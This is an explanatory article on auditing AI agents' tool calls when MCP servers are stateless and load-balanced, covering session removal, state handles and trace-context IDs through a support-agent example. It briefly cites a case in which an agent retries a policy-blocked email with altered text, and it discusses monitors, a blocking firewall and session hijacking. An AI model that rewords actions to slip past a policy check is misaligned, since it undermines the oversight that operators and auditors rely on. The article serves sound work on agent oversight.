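# How stateless, load-balanced infrastructure affects the auditing of AI agents' actions

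## What must an auditor be able to find out about an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it change things outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file, sending an email or issuing a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Auditing an agent means establishing from records what it did. Agents do much of their work by sending requests to servers, so servers hold a large part of those records. Companies that run servers at scale prefer designs in which any machine can handle any request and keeps nothing once it has answered. These designs are robust and cheap to run, but they remove the easiest way to tell which requests belong together.

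### How an agent's request reaches a server

The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, by which time it may have made hundreds of calls. An agent run is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the last action.

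Some tools run on the user's machine, while others are provided by tool servers, which carry out actions for an agent, such as searching or deleting records. The main standard for connecting to these servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents discover and call tools. Many organisations put a gateway between their agents and the servers to check or record the agents' requests.

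A busy tool server usually runs as several identical instances of one program behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over them. If an instance stores something from an earlier request, such as the contents of a half-filled shopping basket, either the next request has to reach that same instance or all the instances have to share the stored data. A stateless server keeps nothing between requests, so it needs neither arrangement. In *Stateless*, the Agentic AI Foundation's write-up of a talk by two MCP maintainers, Kurtis Van Gent of Google Cloud explains that every request carries everything a server needs to handle it, which lets any server in the pool process it. Van Gent also expects easier debugging, because an engineer can inspect a self-contained request directly. That is true when a single request is faulty, but an auditor more often has to examine several requests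 that are each fine on their own.

Earlier versions of MCP had a protocol session. The server issued an ID at first contact, the client attached it to every later request, and both sides treated the series as one connection. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in the revision of July 28, 2026. A session never corresponded neatly to a conversation or to an agent run. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the removal, reports that ChatGPT opened a fresh session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the program closed. (Vendors also use the word for other things. In Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a session is an append-only log.)

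### Two runs of a support agent

Suppose a company gives its customer-support staff an agent, and two of them, Ana and Ben, each give it a task at about the same time. Each run makes six calls to the same tool server: search the customer records, read one, read another, export the records to a file, upload the file to an outside file-sharing site, and delete the local copy. The tool server has three instances, A, B and C. The agent logs in everywhere with one service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so Ana's and Ben's calls arrive under the same name. The load balancer sends the twelve calls to the instances in rotation. The table shows the order in which the calls arrived and which instance handled each one.

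| | search | read | read | export | upload | delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's run | 1st, A | 3rd, C | 4th, A | 6th, C | 10th, A | 11th, B |
| Ben's run | 2nd, B | 5th, B | 7th, A | 8th, B | 9th, C | 12th, C |

Support staff export records and upload files every day, and deleting a temporary copy is good practice, so none of these calls is suspicious on its own. But an export followed by an upload in the same run is worth investigating, because customer data may have left the company.

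Suppose each instance keeps a plain log of the time, tool and account for each call. Instance C's log shows a read, an export, an upload and a delete, in that order. Two of these calls came from Ana's run and two from Ben's, but together they look like the sequence an auditor worries about. Ana's upload is in instance A's log, with no export before it. If the auditor merges the three logs by time, the result has two exports followed by two uploads. Pairing them in order matches each export with the wrong upload, because Ana's run exported first but Ben's uploaded first.

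### Four questions about a run

An auditor needs to know which agent did what, in what order and for whom, and whether the record can be trusted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list and distinguishes three terms that people tend to use loosely. Accountability is the goal, which is that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. Auditability is a system's capacity to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour from that evidence.

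They write the result of an audit as $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the verdict (comply or violate), $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the record. Four of these match the four questions. The auditor works out the verdict $\nu$ from the rest, provided the record has the right fields.

A log can record an agent's action and still be useless to an auditor if it leaves out the details. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. If the log of Ana's run records only "export", without a list of customers, the auditor can't tell whose data is at stake.

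The record has to include failed attempts, retries and approvals as well as successful calls, with some indication of where each came in the sequence. In another of their cases, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with altered text, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a retry that got around the policy.

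Responsibility usually runs along a chain, from a user to an agent to a tool to some further service. Nian and colleagues describe agent A handing a task to agent B, which then calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's involvement. In the support example, the missing link is earlier, between the user and the agent, because the shared service account hides which of two people set the task.

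How far an auditor can trust a record depends on whether someone could have changed it undetected. An ordinary database table that administrators can edit is easy to search but provides weak evidence. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any way to detect tampering.

Their most useful point for stateless systems is about missing fields, though they say it is not a deep result. A machine-checkable rule might ban external network calls after access to a certain class of data unless something has sanitised the data first. When such a rule is checked against a record, the result can be complied with, violated or undecidable. If the rule needs a field that is absent from every logged step that could have supplied it, the result is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. The company might have a rule that no run may upload customer records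 it has exported. Checking this rule requires a field that identifies the run. The logs of instances A, B and C have no such field, so the rule is undecidable for both Ana and Ben, even though the logs list all twelve calls.

### Monitoring during the run, and what it took from the session

Auditing happens after an agent acts, while monitoring happens as it works and can stop an action before it takes effect. Nian and colleagues argue against relying on monitoring alone, as some engineers would, because a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. This seems right, and one component can both block actions and record them. Their firewall, Aegis, sits between the model's tool call and its execution. It allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed record in every case. In their tests, it stopped all 48 prepared attacks, wrongly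 flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is tiny next to the seconds a model takes to respond. However, the group was testing its own tool, and 48 attacks is not many.

An auditor can collect the logs of all three instances a week later, but a monitor at instance A has to assess Ana's upload when it arrives, while the matching export is in the log of instance C. If the monitor checks only the arguments of the current call, both the upload and the file will look ordinary. To do better, it needs to identify which earlier calls belong with this one. Where a session existed, it roughly identified those calls. Monitoring used sessions in four ways.

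The simplest was grouping log lines. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists seven fields for an agent's log entries: timestamp, trace ID, agent ID, session ID, operation type, decision rationale and outcome. If each line has a session ID, an investigator can filter three instances' logs down to one client's activity with a single query.

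Sessions also helped to attribute actions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and more than 2,500 MCP servers, first ran its service without sessions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this worked well except that the team could not track which clients were making which calls, so it added session IDs for analytics. These IDs let the team link calls to a client program, but not to the person or task behind them.

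To enforce a rate limit of, say, one export per hour, a server must count exports under some key. Alexander notes that some servers used the session ID. If the key were the shared service account instead, Ana's export would use up Ben's allowance.

The last use was to set a baseline of normal behaviour, so that unusual behaviour stands out. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, are an example of a baseline from a company that can link requests. The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. These figures make a three-hour turn easy to flag, but nobody can calculate them without linking the requests in each turn.

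Grouping log lines by session worked less well than this description suggests. When ChatGPT opened a session for each tool call, every log line ended up in its own group, and when clients did not resume sessions, the grouping broke at each restart.

### What each party can see

No single log has to hold everything an auditor needs if the parties involved can combine their records. How much those records cover varies a good deal, as the support example shows when the company routes its tool calls through a gateway.

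| Party | What it can record of the two runs | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Each user's instruction, all six calls in order, and the results | What the tool server did beyond what it reported back |
| Model provider | Each prompt, usually with the conversation so far | A reliable link between requests; proof that a call took effect |
| Gateway | All twelve tool calls, in order of arrival | The instructions, unless model traffic also passes through it; any local actions |
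| Tool server | The calls that reach its own instances | The conversation; calls to other tool servers |
| Database | Eight queries (searches, reads, exports) from one service account | Both uploads; any sign of Ana or Ben |

The harness is by far the best source of evidence, and it comes closest to answering the first three questions on its own. But it belongs to the agent's operator, so an outside auditor depends on the operator to keep the record and hand it over unaltered. The harness can also be fragile. Anthropic points out that harnesses often run in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the files they work on, and that when the container fails, the run is lost.

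A model provider can receive nearly the whole history of a run in a single request. Anthropic's Messages API, which other companies' programs use to query Claude, is stateless by default, so the client sends the full conversation again with each request. Codex does the same with OpenAI's interface. Bolin explains that this keeps every request stateless and suits customers who have opted for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. When Ana's agent asks for the upload, the prompt already contains the export.

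Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests to its public API into sessions of agent activity. Its study examined 998,481 tool calls one at a time, each with its conversation history, and could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through. Anthropic could follow whole workflows only in Claude Code, where it also runs the harness. Each Codex prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the one before, so a provider could link requests by matching their prompts, but only if it keeps the prompts and the harness doesn't alter the history.

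The tool server's narrow view is deliberate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host, the application that contains the harness. This protects users from tool servers that are compromised or try to read more than they need. It also means that if the company had bought its export and upload tools from different vendors, neither vendor could have noticed the sequence.

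Harnesses commonly narrow these views further by starting subagents, extra agents that each do part of the job in their own conversation. Alexander found no convention on whether a subagent shared its parent's session or got a separate one. If Ana's agent passed the upload to a subagent, the model provider would receive a second conversation that might contain little more than a file name and a destination.

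The other practice is compaction. Models can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's understanding of what came before. After that, the prompts no longer spell out the earlier calls. If compaction happens between Ana's export and her upload, the request that leads to the upload may have no readable trace of the export, and a provider that matches prompts by their opening text can't link the requests before compaction to those after it. The harness can still keep a full log, but only if its developers make it record each call before compaction removes that call from the conversation.

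## Why did agent infrastructure drop sessions, and what was lost?

A harness's log is only as reliable as the company that keeps it, so tool servers and gateways also need their own way to identify which calls belong together. Until July 2026, MCP's protocol session gave them a rough way to do this. The maintainers removed it because it made tool servers awkward to run at scale and because, after more than a year, client programs still used different definitions of a session. Alexander's proposal covers the effect on logs in one short paragraph near the end.

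### What a session costs behind a load balancer

Suppose Ana's agent connects under the old rules. It starts with a handshake, which the load balancer happens to send to instance A. Instance A stores the new session in its own memory and returns an ID, which the agent attaches to its next request, the search. If the load balancer sends the search to instance B, the call fails because B has no record of the session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers gave this dependence of each session on a single instance as a reason for Specification Enhancement Proposal 2575 (SEP-2575), which removed the handshake.

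Operators could get round this with sticky routing, in which the load balancer reads the session ID and sends every request in a session to the same instance. But then one instance may have several heavy users while others are idle, and adding an instance at a busy moment doesn't help sessions already under way. Operators could instead use a session store that all the instances share. Any instance can then handle any request, but each request needs an extra lookup, and the store is one more component that can fail. A migration guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists the work that sessions required: creating them, keeping their connections in memory, cleaning them up and making sure the load balancer sent each request to the right place.

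Sharing sessions was also difficult. Alexander points out that MCP's official TypeScript library kept session data in private fields and offered no public way to rebuild a session on another machine. A company using the unmodified library therefore depended on one instance staying up, but instances often crash or get replaced when operators release a new version. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, a vendor's guide to the change, notes that a session-based client may stay tied to a failed instance, while a stateless request can go to any healthy one.

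Under the old rules in Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), a client had to start a new session with a fresh handshake after its previous one ended. Nothing linked the new session ID to the old one, so if instance A had failed between Ana's export and her upload, the two calls would have appeared in the logs under unrelated IDs.

Operators of model servers, by contrast, have a reason to keep a conversation on one machine. Successive prompts in a run overlap heavily, so a machine that has kept its intermediate calculations from the previous request can reuse them. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, tool servers should list their tools in a fixed order under MCP's new revision. This helps with reuse because the list usually becomes part of the prompt. For an auditor, though, this kind of routing doesn't amount to a session, because the operator can send the next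 request to a different machine at any time, and the only effect is a slower answer.

### One tool call, before and after

In the November 25, 2025 revision, a client had to send its name, protocol version and capabilities (the optional features it supported) before it could call a tool. The server replied with its own details and, if its developers had chosen to use sessions, a session ID. In the July 28, 2026 revision, the client sends the tool call straight away and includes its details in a metadata field on every request.

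| | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | Client and server exchange a handshake | Nothing |
| Link between calls | The `Mcp-Session-Id` header, if the server issued an ID | None in the protocol |
| Client's name and version | Client sends them once | Client should send them with every request |
| Tool name | In the body of the request | In the body and in a header |
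| State kept between calls | Often attached to the session | Stored under a handle that the agent passes back |
| Question to the user during a call | Server asks over an open connection | Server returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
| Broken connection | Client may be able to resume the response | Client sends the request again with a new request ID |
| Long-running tasks | Client can ask for a list | Client needs the handle of each task |

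Some of these changes help auditors. An auditor can now identify the client program from a single log line, without searching for the handshake that introduced it, although the client fills in that field itself, so it doesn't prove identity. The tool's name is now in a header too, and InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) stresses that a gateway can use the new headers to route, throttle and meter calls without opening the body. The company's gateway could log "export" and "upload" with very little extra work.

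Such a log is accurate only if the header matches the body. A faulty or malicious client could write "search" in the header and "export" in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers would record the wrong tool. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires any server that reads the body to compare the two and reject the request if they differ. It also advises gateways that enforce policy based on these headers to reject requests that use older revisions, which lacked this check.

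Broken connections have become harder to interpret. A server must now treat a dropped connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but the action may already have taken effect by then. If the client still wants the result, it must resend the request under a new ID. If Ana's connection had dropped just after the file went out, the tool server's log might show two uploads where her agent meant to make one. The harness's log would show that the second was a retry, but the tool server doesn't have that log.

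### How a server remembers things without a session

A tool server can still store things between calls, but it has to give each stored item a name, called a state handle. In Alexander's example of a shop, a tool called `create_basket` returns the ID `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes this back as an ordinary argument when it adds a pair of shoes or checks out. The protocol has no special field for handles, so they travel as plain text. Many servers already worked this way. GitHub's server returns the number of a new pull request (a proposed change to code), and Stripe's returns a customer ID.

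The basket still has to be stored where every instance can reach it, so a shop with several instances still needs a shared database. But servers that keep no state between requests no longer have to manage sessions.

For an auditor, a handle is in some ways better than a session ID. It appears in any log that includes each call's arguments, and because it is part of the conversation, it survives a restart that would have ended a session. But it identifies a piece of work, and a run may involve several pieces of work or only part of one. Alexander describes subagents that fill one shared basket while each drives its own browser, and a user who hands a basket to a colleague. If compaction shortens the history and leaves out the basket's ID, the agent may create a second basket, and the log will show two pieces of work with no visible connection.

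A tool may need to stop partway through a call to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. Servers used to send the question over an open connection and wait, which tied the call to one instance. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (SEP-2322; Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither shared storage nor sticky routing. The server ends the call by returning the question with a block of data, the request state, that records how far it got. The client asks the user the question and repeats the original call with the answer and the same block attached, and any instance can continue from there.

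One approved deletion therefore reaches the tool server as two requests, with different request IDs and possibly on different instances. The earlier revision had a special ID for questions that sent the user to a web page, but the maintainers removed it along with the notification that used it. A server that needs to match questions with retries now has to put its own identifier in the request state. If its developers didn't include one, an auditor may struggle to show which question an approval answered.

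The client also holds the request state between the two requests and could change it. The example in the Model Context Protocol release candidate decodes to readable text containing a step number and a list of three files. The specification requires servers to protect the request state against tampering, and the protocol's TypeScript library includes optional code that signs it and by default rejects it after ten minutes. A valid signature shows that the server issued the request state, but not that a human answered the question, because the client supplies the answer.

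Still, approvals may become more common now that stateless servers can request them. Supabase, a database company, already ran its tool server without sessions, so it could not easily ask users questions during a call. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, said in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that Supabase's tools can now request confirmation before a query deletes data. The protocol's maintainers also made it a firm rule that a server may question the user only while handling a client request, so each question is now tied to a call.

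A server can answer a call for a long-running job with a task handle, which the client uses to check on progress. In the earlier, experimental version, a client could also request a list of tasks, which monitors might have used. The maintainers dropped the list because, without sessions, they could not safely limit it to the tasks a given client should see. The operator can still look in the server's database, but an outside monitor that missed the reply containing a handle cannot request the handle later.

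The same revision deprecates MCP's logging feature, which lets a tool server send log messages to the client while it works on a request, so that the harness can store them beside its own record of the call. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should avoid it, and servers may send log messages only for requests that set a log level. The maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry instead, an open standard for collecting traces, measurements and logs from many services. The revision also standardizes the field names for trace context, which lets those services join their records. With OpenTelemetry, log messages will go to a monitoring system that the tool server's operator runs, and the harness may no longer receive them.

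### Did anyone rely on sessions?

SEP-2575 alone would have let tool servers run behind an ordinary load balancer, with sessions as an optional extra. In SEP-2567, Alexander argued for removing sessions entirely, mainly because nobody could say when one began or ended. ChatGPT's sessions lasted for a single call, so anything the server stored in one was lost before the next call. Anthropic's Claude.ai worked the same way until shortly before the proposal. Web clients typically started a new session with each page load, and almost no client resumed an old session after a disconnection or restart. A developer who attached a browser window to a session couldn't know whether it would last for one call or for a week.

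Making sessions optional would also have left clients making redundant requests, even to stateless servers. Under the old rules, a server could change its list of tools mid-session, for instance by adding a `query` tool once the agent had connected to a database. Clients couldn't tell which servers did this, so they had to fetch every list again in every session. An agent with 20 subagents and 5 tool servers would make 100 requests for lists when 5 would be enough. The new revision forbids such changes, which also helps auditors slightly. The tools available to Ana's agent still depend on its credentials and on the server's version at the time, but no longer on its earlier calls, so an auditor doesn't have to replay those calls to find out what the agent could have done.

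Alexander also reports a survey of who would be affected, in which a language model classified a random sample of 1,000 public code repositories of MCP servers. In 90.0% of them, the application made no reference to the session ID, and another 6.3% contained only standard set-up code. The remaining repositories stored application data under the ID (2.5%), used it for sticky routing (0.7%) or tied login data to it (0.5%).

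This is good evidence that the change would break few servers, but much weaker evidence about its effect on monitoring. A gateway or security product can read the session header from passing traffic even if the tool server's code never mentions it. Many such products are closed source, and companies seldom publish their internal gateways. The survey also counts each repository equally, so a gateway that carries calls for thousands of servers has the same weight as a hobby project. None of the published categories covers logging, even though some servers used the ID for logging, according to the proposal.

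People who work with this data disagree about how much the session ID was worth. Hugging Face needed it for its analytics, while Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer quoted in the release announcement, expects the stateless protocol to make analytics for customers' servers easier to add. The proposal's evidence is strongest for public tool servers, whose operators don't control the programs that call them and couldn't tell whether a session ID stood for one call or a month of work. In the support example, though, one company runs both the agent and the tool server. It could have had its harness open a new session for each run, which would have made the ID exactly what an auditor needs. The change took that option away from companies like this one.

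Even so, the ID was never guaranteed to be there for a monitor to use. The old specification let servers omit it, and all the official libraries except the PHP one already had a mode that left it out.

### What can replace the session ID in logs

Alexander acknowledges that servers that tagged traces, logs or rate-limit counts with the session ID can no longer do so. They should now use either the principal (the authenticated identity behind a request) or a correlation ID attached to each request.

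Neither suggestion is complete. In the support example, the principal is the service account, which is the same for both runs. Separate logins for Ana and Ben would distinguish their runs, but not two tasks that Ana sets on the same afternoon. The proposal also doesn't specify who creates the correlation ID or how long it lasts. If each request gets a new ID, it can link the gateway's and the tool server's records of the same upload, but it can't link the upload to the export. The ID can link those only if the harness reuses it throughout a run.

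On May 4, 2026, Wallarm, a company that sells protection for web interfaces, released a feature that uses the session header to group agents' calls into sessions. According to Wallarm's *MCP Sessions*, the product inspects traffic on its way to a tool server, reads the session ID from the header and displays each session's calls in order, with the tool names, the arguments and any attacks it has detected. It keeps these records for seven days. With one session per run, an investigator could have opened Ana's session and seen the export followed by the upload. But the proposal to remove the header was already almost eight weeks old when the feature came out, and the maintainers settled the text of the new revision on May 21.

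Calls that follow the new revision no longer include the header, and a server that supports only this revision should ignore it if an older client sends it. Wallarm's default rule therefore can't group these calls by session. On July 25, three days before the final release, Wallarm's *API Sessions Overview* still described grouping by that header. Neither its *Native Node Artifact Versions and Changelog*, which covers releases up to November 16, nor its *NGINX Node Artifact Versions and Changelog*, which goes up to October 26, mentions a new default. The entries on MCP since the final release concern a possible memory leak and better discovery of servers. Wallarm may have changed the grouping in its cloud service without listing it there.

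Customers can also configure Wallarm to look for the session ID elsewhere. A company that controls its harness could have it write a run ID into a custom header and point Wallarm to that header. This would restore the old view and probably improve on it, but someone has to know that it is necessary. Before July, the grouping needed no configuration if the server issued IDs.

Wallarm sells a second product that doesn't depend on MCP sessions. *AI Hypervisor Overview* describes software that attaches to agents' machines running on Amazon's Kubernetes service and attributes each call to the user who triggered it. The software follows trace context where services pass it on, and otherwise matches the operating-system threads that handled the requests. Customers can use it to cut off everything under a given user or trace ID, according to the launch notes. It suits a company that monitors its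 own agents, but not the operator of a public tool server, who can't install software on customers' machines.

Another vendor, MCPcat, provides analytics for tool servers and guesses which calls belong to the same session. It groups two calls if the same user made them with the same client program no more than 30 minutes apart. Each call from an unidentified user becomes its own session, which MCPcat says leaves tracking "severely limited". This rule suits people who work in one sitting, but an agent that waits 40 minutes for a slow job would appear as two sessions, and two agents that share an account would appear as one.

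Wallarm argues more generally that an attack viewed in isolation lacks the context an investigator needs. Both companies sell the remedy for the problem they describe, so their claims about its urgency warrant some caution. But the problem follows from the protocol's design, and readers can verify it independently.

The change is also arriving unevenly. The new revision removed sessions without a transition period, so servers that rely on sessions are staying on the old revision until they are ready to move. Clients that support both revisions use whichever one the server supports. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that the company was still rolling out support across its products. So for some time, a single run may have a session ID at one tool server and none at another.

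### Stolen sessions and exposed handles

Session IDs were convenient but also a security risk. Alexander cites MCP's official Python library, which looked up sessions by ID alone and didn't check whether a request came from the user who had opened the session. Any other logged-in user who obtained the ID could take over the session. A monitor that grouped calls by session would then have listed the intruder's calls among the victim's. That is worse for an auditor than having no groups, because the record looks complete but attributes some calls to the wrong person.

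This attack can't happen without a session to take over. Handles bring back part of the risk, and they turn up in more places than session IDs did, including chat logs and the instructions that agents give to subagents. Alexander advises checking every handle against the identity behind the request. A server without logins can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. For these servers, the proposal recommends long random handles that expire. The protocol can't enforce any of this guidance, and a server that skips the check has much the same weakness as the old Python library.

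### The twelve calls without a session

Suppose the tool server's three instances combine their logs of Ana's and Ben's runs. The export tool returns a handle for the new file, and the upload and delete tools take that handle as an argument. How well the calls can be grouped into runs depends on which key the log uses.

| Key | Result |
|---|---|
| Old session ID, new session for each call | Twelve groups of one |
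| Old session ID, one session for the whole harness | One group of twelve |
| Old session ID, new session for each run | Two groups of six |
| Service account | One group of twelve |
| MCPcat's rule, with the service account as the user | One group of twelve, if no gap exceeds 30 minutes |
| File handle | Two groups of three, with the searches and reads left over |
| ID that the harness sets for each run | Two groups of six |

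The file handle is more useful than its row suggests, because it pairs each export with the right upload even though Ana exported first and Ben uploaded first. It therefore shows that both exported files left the company, but not who asked for this. The pairing would fail if Ana's agent had copied the records into a new file before uploading them, because the copy would have a different handle.

An auditor can almost solve the puzzle with the request IDs that clients attach to their messages. Under the old rules, a client could not use the same request ID twice in one session, so the session ID and the request ID together identified a single request. Now a request ID only has to differ from those of the client's other unanswered requests. Alexander mentions that the official TypeScript and Python libraries count upwards. If each run has its own client and makes no other requests, both will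 number their calls from 1 to 6, and the combined log will read 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6. An auditor who knows that there were two clients can work out which reads came before which export, because the first 3 can only belong with the first 2, and so on. But both uploads have the number 5, and both exports came before either of them, so the auditor still can't make the important match, between each upload and its export.

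An ID that the harness creates for each run works as well as the best kind of session, without requiring any instance to store anything. But the harness has to send the ID with every call, and MCP doesn't require it to.

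## How does distributed tracing join separate requests into one sequence?

Web companies had to link requests across many machines long before AI agents existed. Their method, distributed tracing, attaches a shared ID to every request, much like a run ID, along with the ID of the operation that caused the request. Engineers can use these IDs to arrange records from many machines into a tree.

### How Google traced a web search

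A single Google search in 2010 could involve thousands of machines, and when a search was slow, engineers often couldn't tell which service was causing the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso et al., 2010) describes the system Google built to find out. The paper compares two ways of linking records. Black-box methods use only the messages that machines exchange and infer statistically which ones belong together. MCPcat's 30-minute rule is a crude method of a similar kind. Annotation-based methods tag every record with an identifier that leads back to the original request. They need less data to be accurate, but they require adding code to the programs that handle the request. Google chose annotation, which took little work because nearly all its programs used the same few libraries.

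In Dapper, a trace records everything done for one search, and each operation within it is a span with a start and an end time. All spans in a trace have the same trace ID, and each has its own span ID. Every span except the first, called the root, also has the ID of its parent, which is the span that caused it.

If the server that receives the search needs results from an index server, it includes the trace ID and its own span ID in its request. The index server assigns its work a new span ID and records the first server's span as the parent. Both servers write their spans to log files on their own disks. Collection software later copies these files to a central store, groups the spans by trace ID and follows the parent IDs to rebuild the tree.

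This works well with stateless servers, because a server needs only what arrived with the request and can discard everything once it has written its log. The rest of the trace takes time to arrive, though. Half of Dapper's data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. An auditor can work with that delay, but even 15 seconds is too long for a monitor that has to decide whether to allow Ana's upload. The monitor has the trace ID immediately, so it can look up the run's earlier calls if a faster store holds them.

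### What travels with each request

Tracing vendors used to have their own formats for these IDs, so a trace could break wherever a request passed from one vendor's software to another's. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the main standards body for the web, set a common format. Its central field is `traceparent`, which for Ana's export call might look like this:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-08b6c1f2a97d3e54-01`

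| Part | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | version | Version of the format |
| `4bf9…4736` | trace-id | The trace; the same on every request in it |
| `08b6…3e54` | parent-id | The caller's span for this request |
| `01` | trace-flags | The caller may have recorded its part (`00` if it did not, since many systems record only a sample) |

The `parent-id` field holds the caller's own span ID, so named because the caller's span becomes the parent of any span the receiver creates. If the receiver then calls another service, it puts its own span ID in that field and keeps the trace ID unchanged. A receiver that gets no valid `traceparent` starts a new trace.

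Under that last rule, if the company's harness does no tracing but the tool server does, the agent's twelve calls produce twelve traces of one call each. ChatGPT's practice of opening a session for every tool call has the same result.

A second field, `tracestate`, carries extra information that tracing products record in their own formats. It is a list of at most 32 entries, and each product adds its entry at the left. An auditor seldom needs this field except to find records that a product stores under its own kind of ID.

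Applications can use a third field, `baggage`, to pass named values such as `tenant.id=tenant-123`. These values can include user and agent identifiers, which W3C bars from the other two fields if they are personal information.

### How MCP carries trace context

W3C defined its format for HTTP headers. MCP messages can also travel over the standard input and output of a program on the user's own machine, which have no headers. The protocol therefore needed a place inside the message itself, and developers had already settled on `_meta`, the metadata field of each request. SEP-414, Cole's *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (2025), made this practice official. Ana's export call would contain the following, alongside the version and capability fields that every request needs:

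```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "export",
    "arguments": { "customers": [1041, 1187] },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-08b6c1f2a97d3e54-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The proposal mainly standardizes three names, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. MCP's own keys in `_meta` normally start with a prefix, and Cole worried that traces would break if some developers added one to these names and others did not. MCP's C# library, Envoy AI Gateway and several monitoring tools already used the names without a prefix, so the protocol made an exception for these three. Cole (2025) also proposed them for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between client programs and agents. That protocol adopted them in June 2026, so a trace can begin in the program where the user types the instruction,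 before the harness does anything.

Sending trace context is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject a request that lacks a protocol version, but a request without `traceparent` is valid. If a client includes the three trace context fields, the rules govern only their format. The protocol now has a standard place for an ID that the harness sets for each run, but the ID will be there only if the harness's developers add it.

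The same document says that a local tool server must not treat everything it receives as one session, because a client may mix unrelated requests over one connection. This applies even when the client started the server as a program on the user's machine and is its only user.

### Rebuilding Ana's and Ben's runs

Suppose the company's harness starts a trace for each run and a span for each tool call, and each instance of the tool server logs the trace ID and parent ID that it receives. The combined log then looks like this, with the IDs cut to four characters:

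| Arrival | Instance | Tool | Trace ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | search | `4bf9` | `91d0` |
| 2nd | B | search | `c07e` | `57aa` |
| 3rd | C | read | `4bf9` | `3ae7` |
| 4th | A | read | `4bf9` | `f25c` |
| 5th | B | read | `c07e` | `e81b` |
| 6th | C | export | `4bf9` | `08b6` |
| 7th | A | read | `c07e` | `2f90` |
| 8th | B | export | `c07e` | `b4c5` |
| 9th | C | upload | `c07e` | `1d68` |
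| 10th | A | upload | `4bf9` | `d714` |
| 11th | B | delete | `4bf9` | `6c3f` |
| 12th | C | delete | `c07e` | `a973` |

Filtering by trace ID gives two groups of six. One includes Ana's export on instance C and her upload on instance A, and the other includes Ben's export on instance B and his upload on instance C. An auditor can now check whether the runs broke the company's rule against uploading exported customer records, which was impossible before. If the file handles match, both runs broke the rule.

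The parent IDs lead to the harness's own records. Adding those, and the database query that instance C made for the export, gives the tree for Ana's run:

```
run                      harness      span 70e2   (root)
├─ search                harness      span 91d0   parent 70e2
│  └─ search             instance A   span 2b17   parent 91d0
├─ read                  harness      span 3ae7   parent 70e2
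│  └─ read               instance C   span 9e40   parent 3ae7
├─ read                  harness      span f25c   parent 70e2
│  └─ read               instance A   span 5d83   parent f25c
├─ export                harness      span 08b6   parent 70e2
│  └─ export             instance C   span c6f1   parent 08b6
│     └─ query           instance C   span 17ae   parent c6f1
├─ upload                harness      span d714   parent 70e2
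│  └─ upload             instance A   span 8a2c   parent d714
└─ delete                harness      span 6c3f   parent 70e2
   └─ delete             instance B   span 43d9   parent 6c3f
```

Ben's tree has the same shape, with his calls going to instances B, B, A, B, C and C. Ana's query still reaches the database identified only by the service account, but the tool server's span for the query places it in her run.

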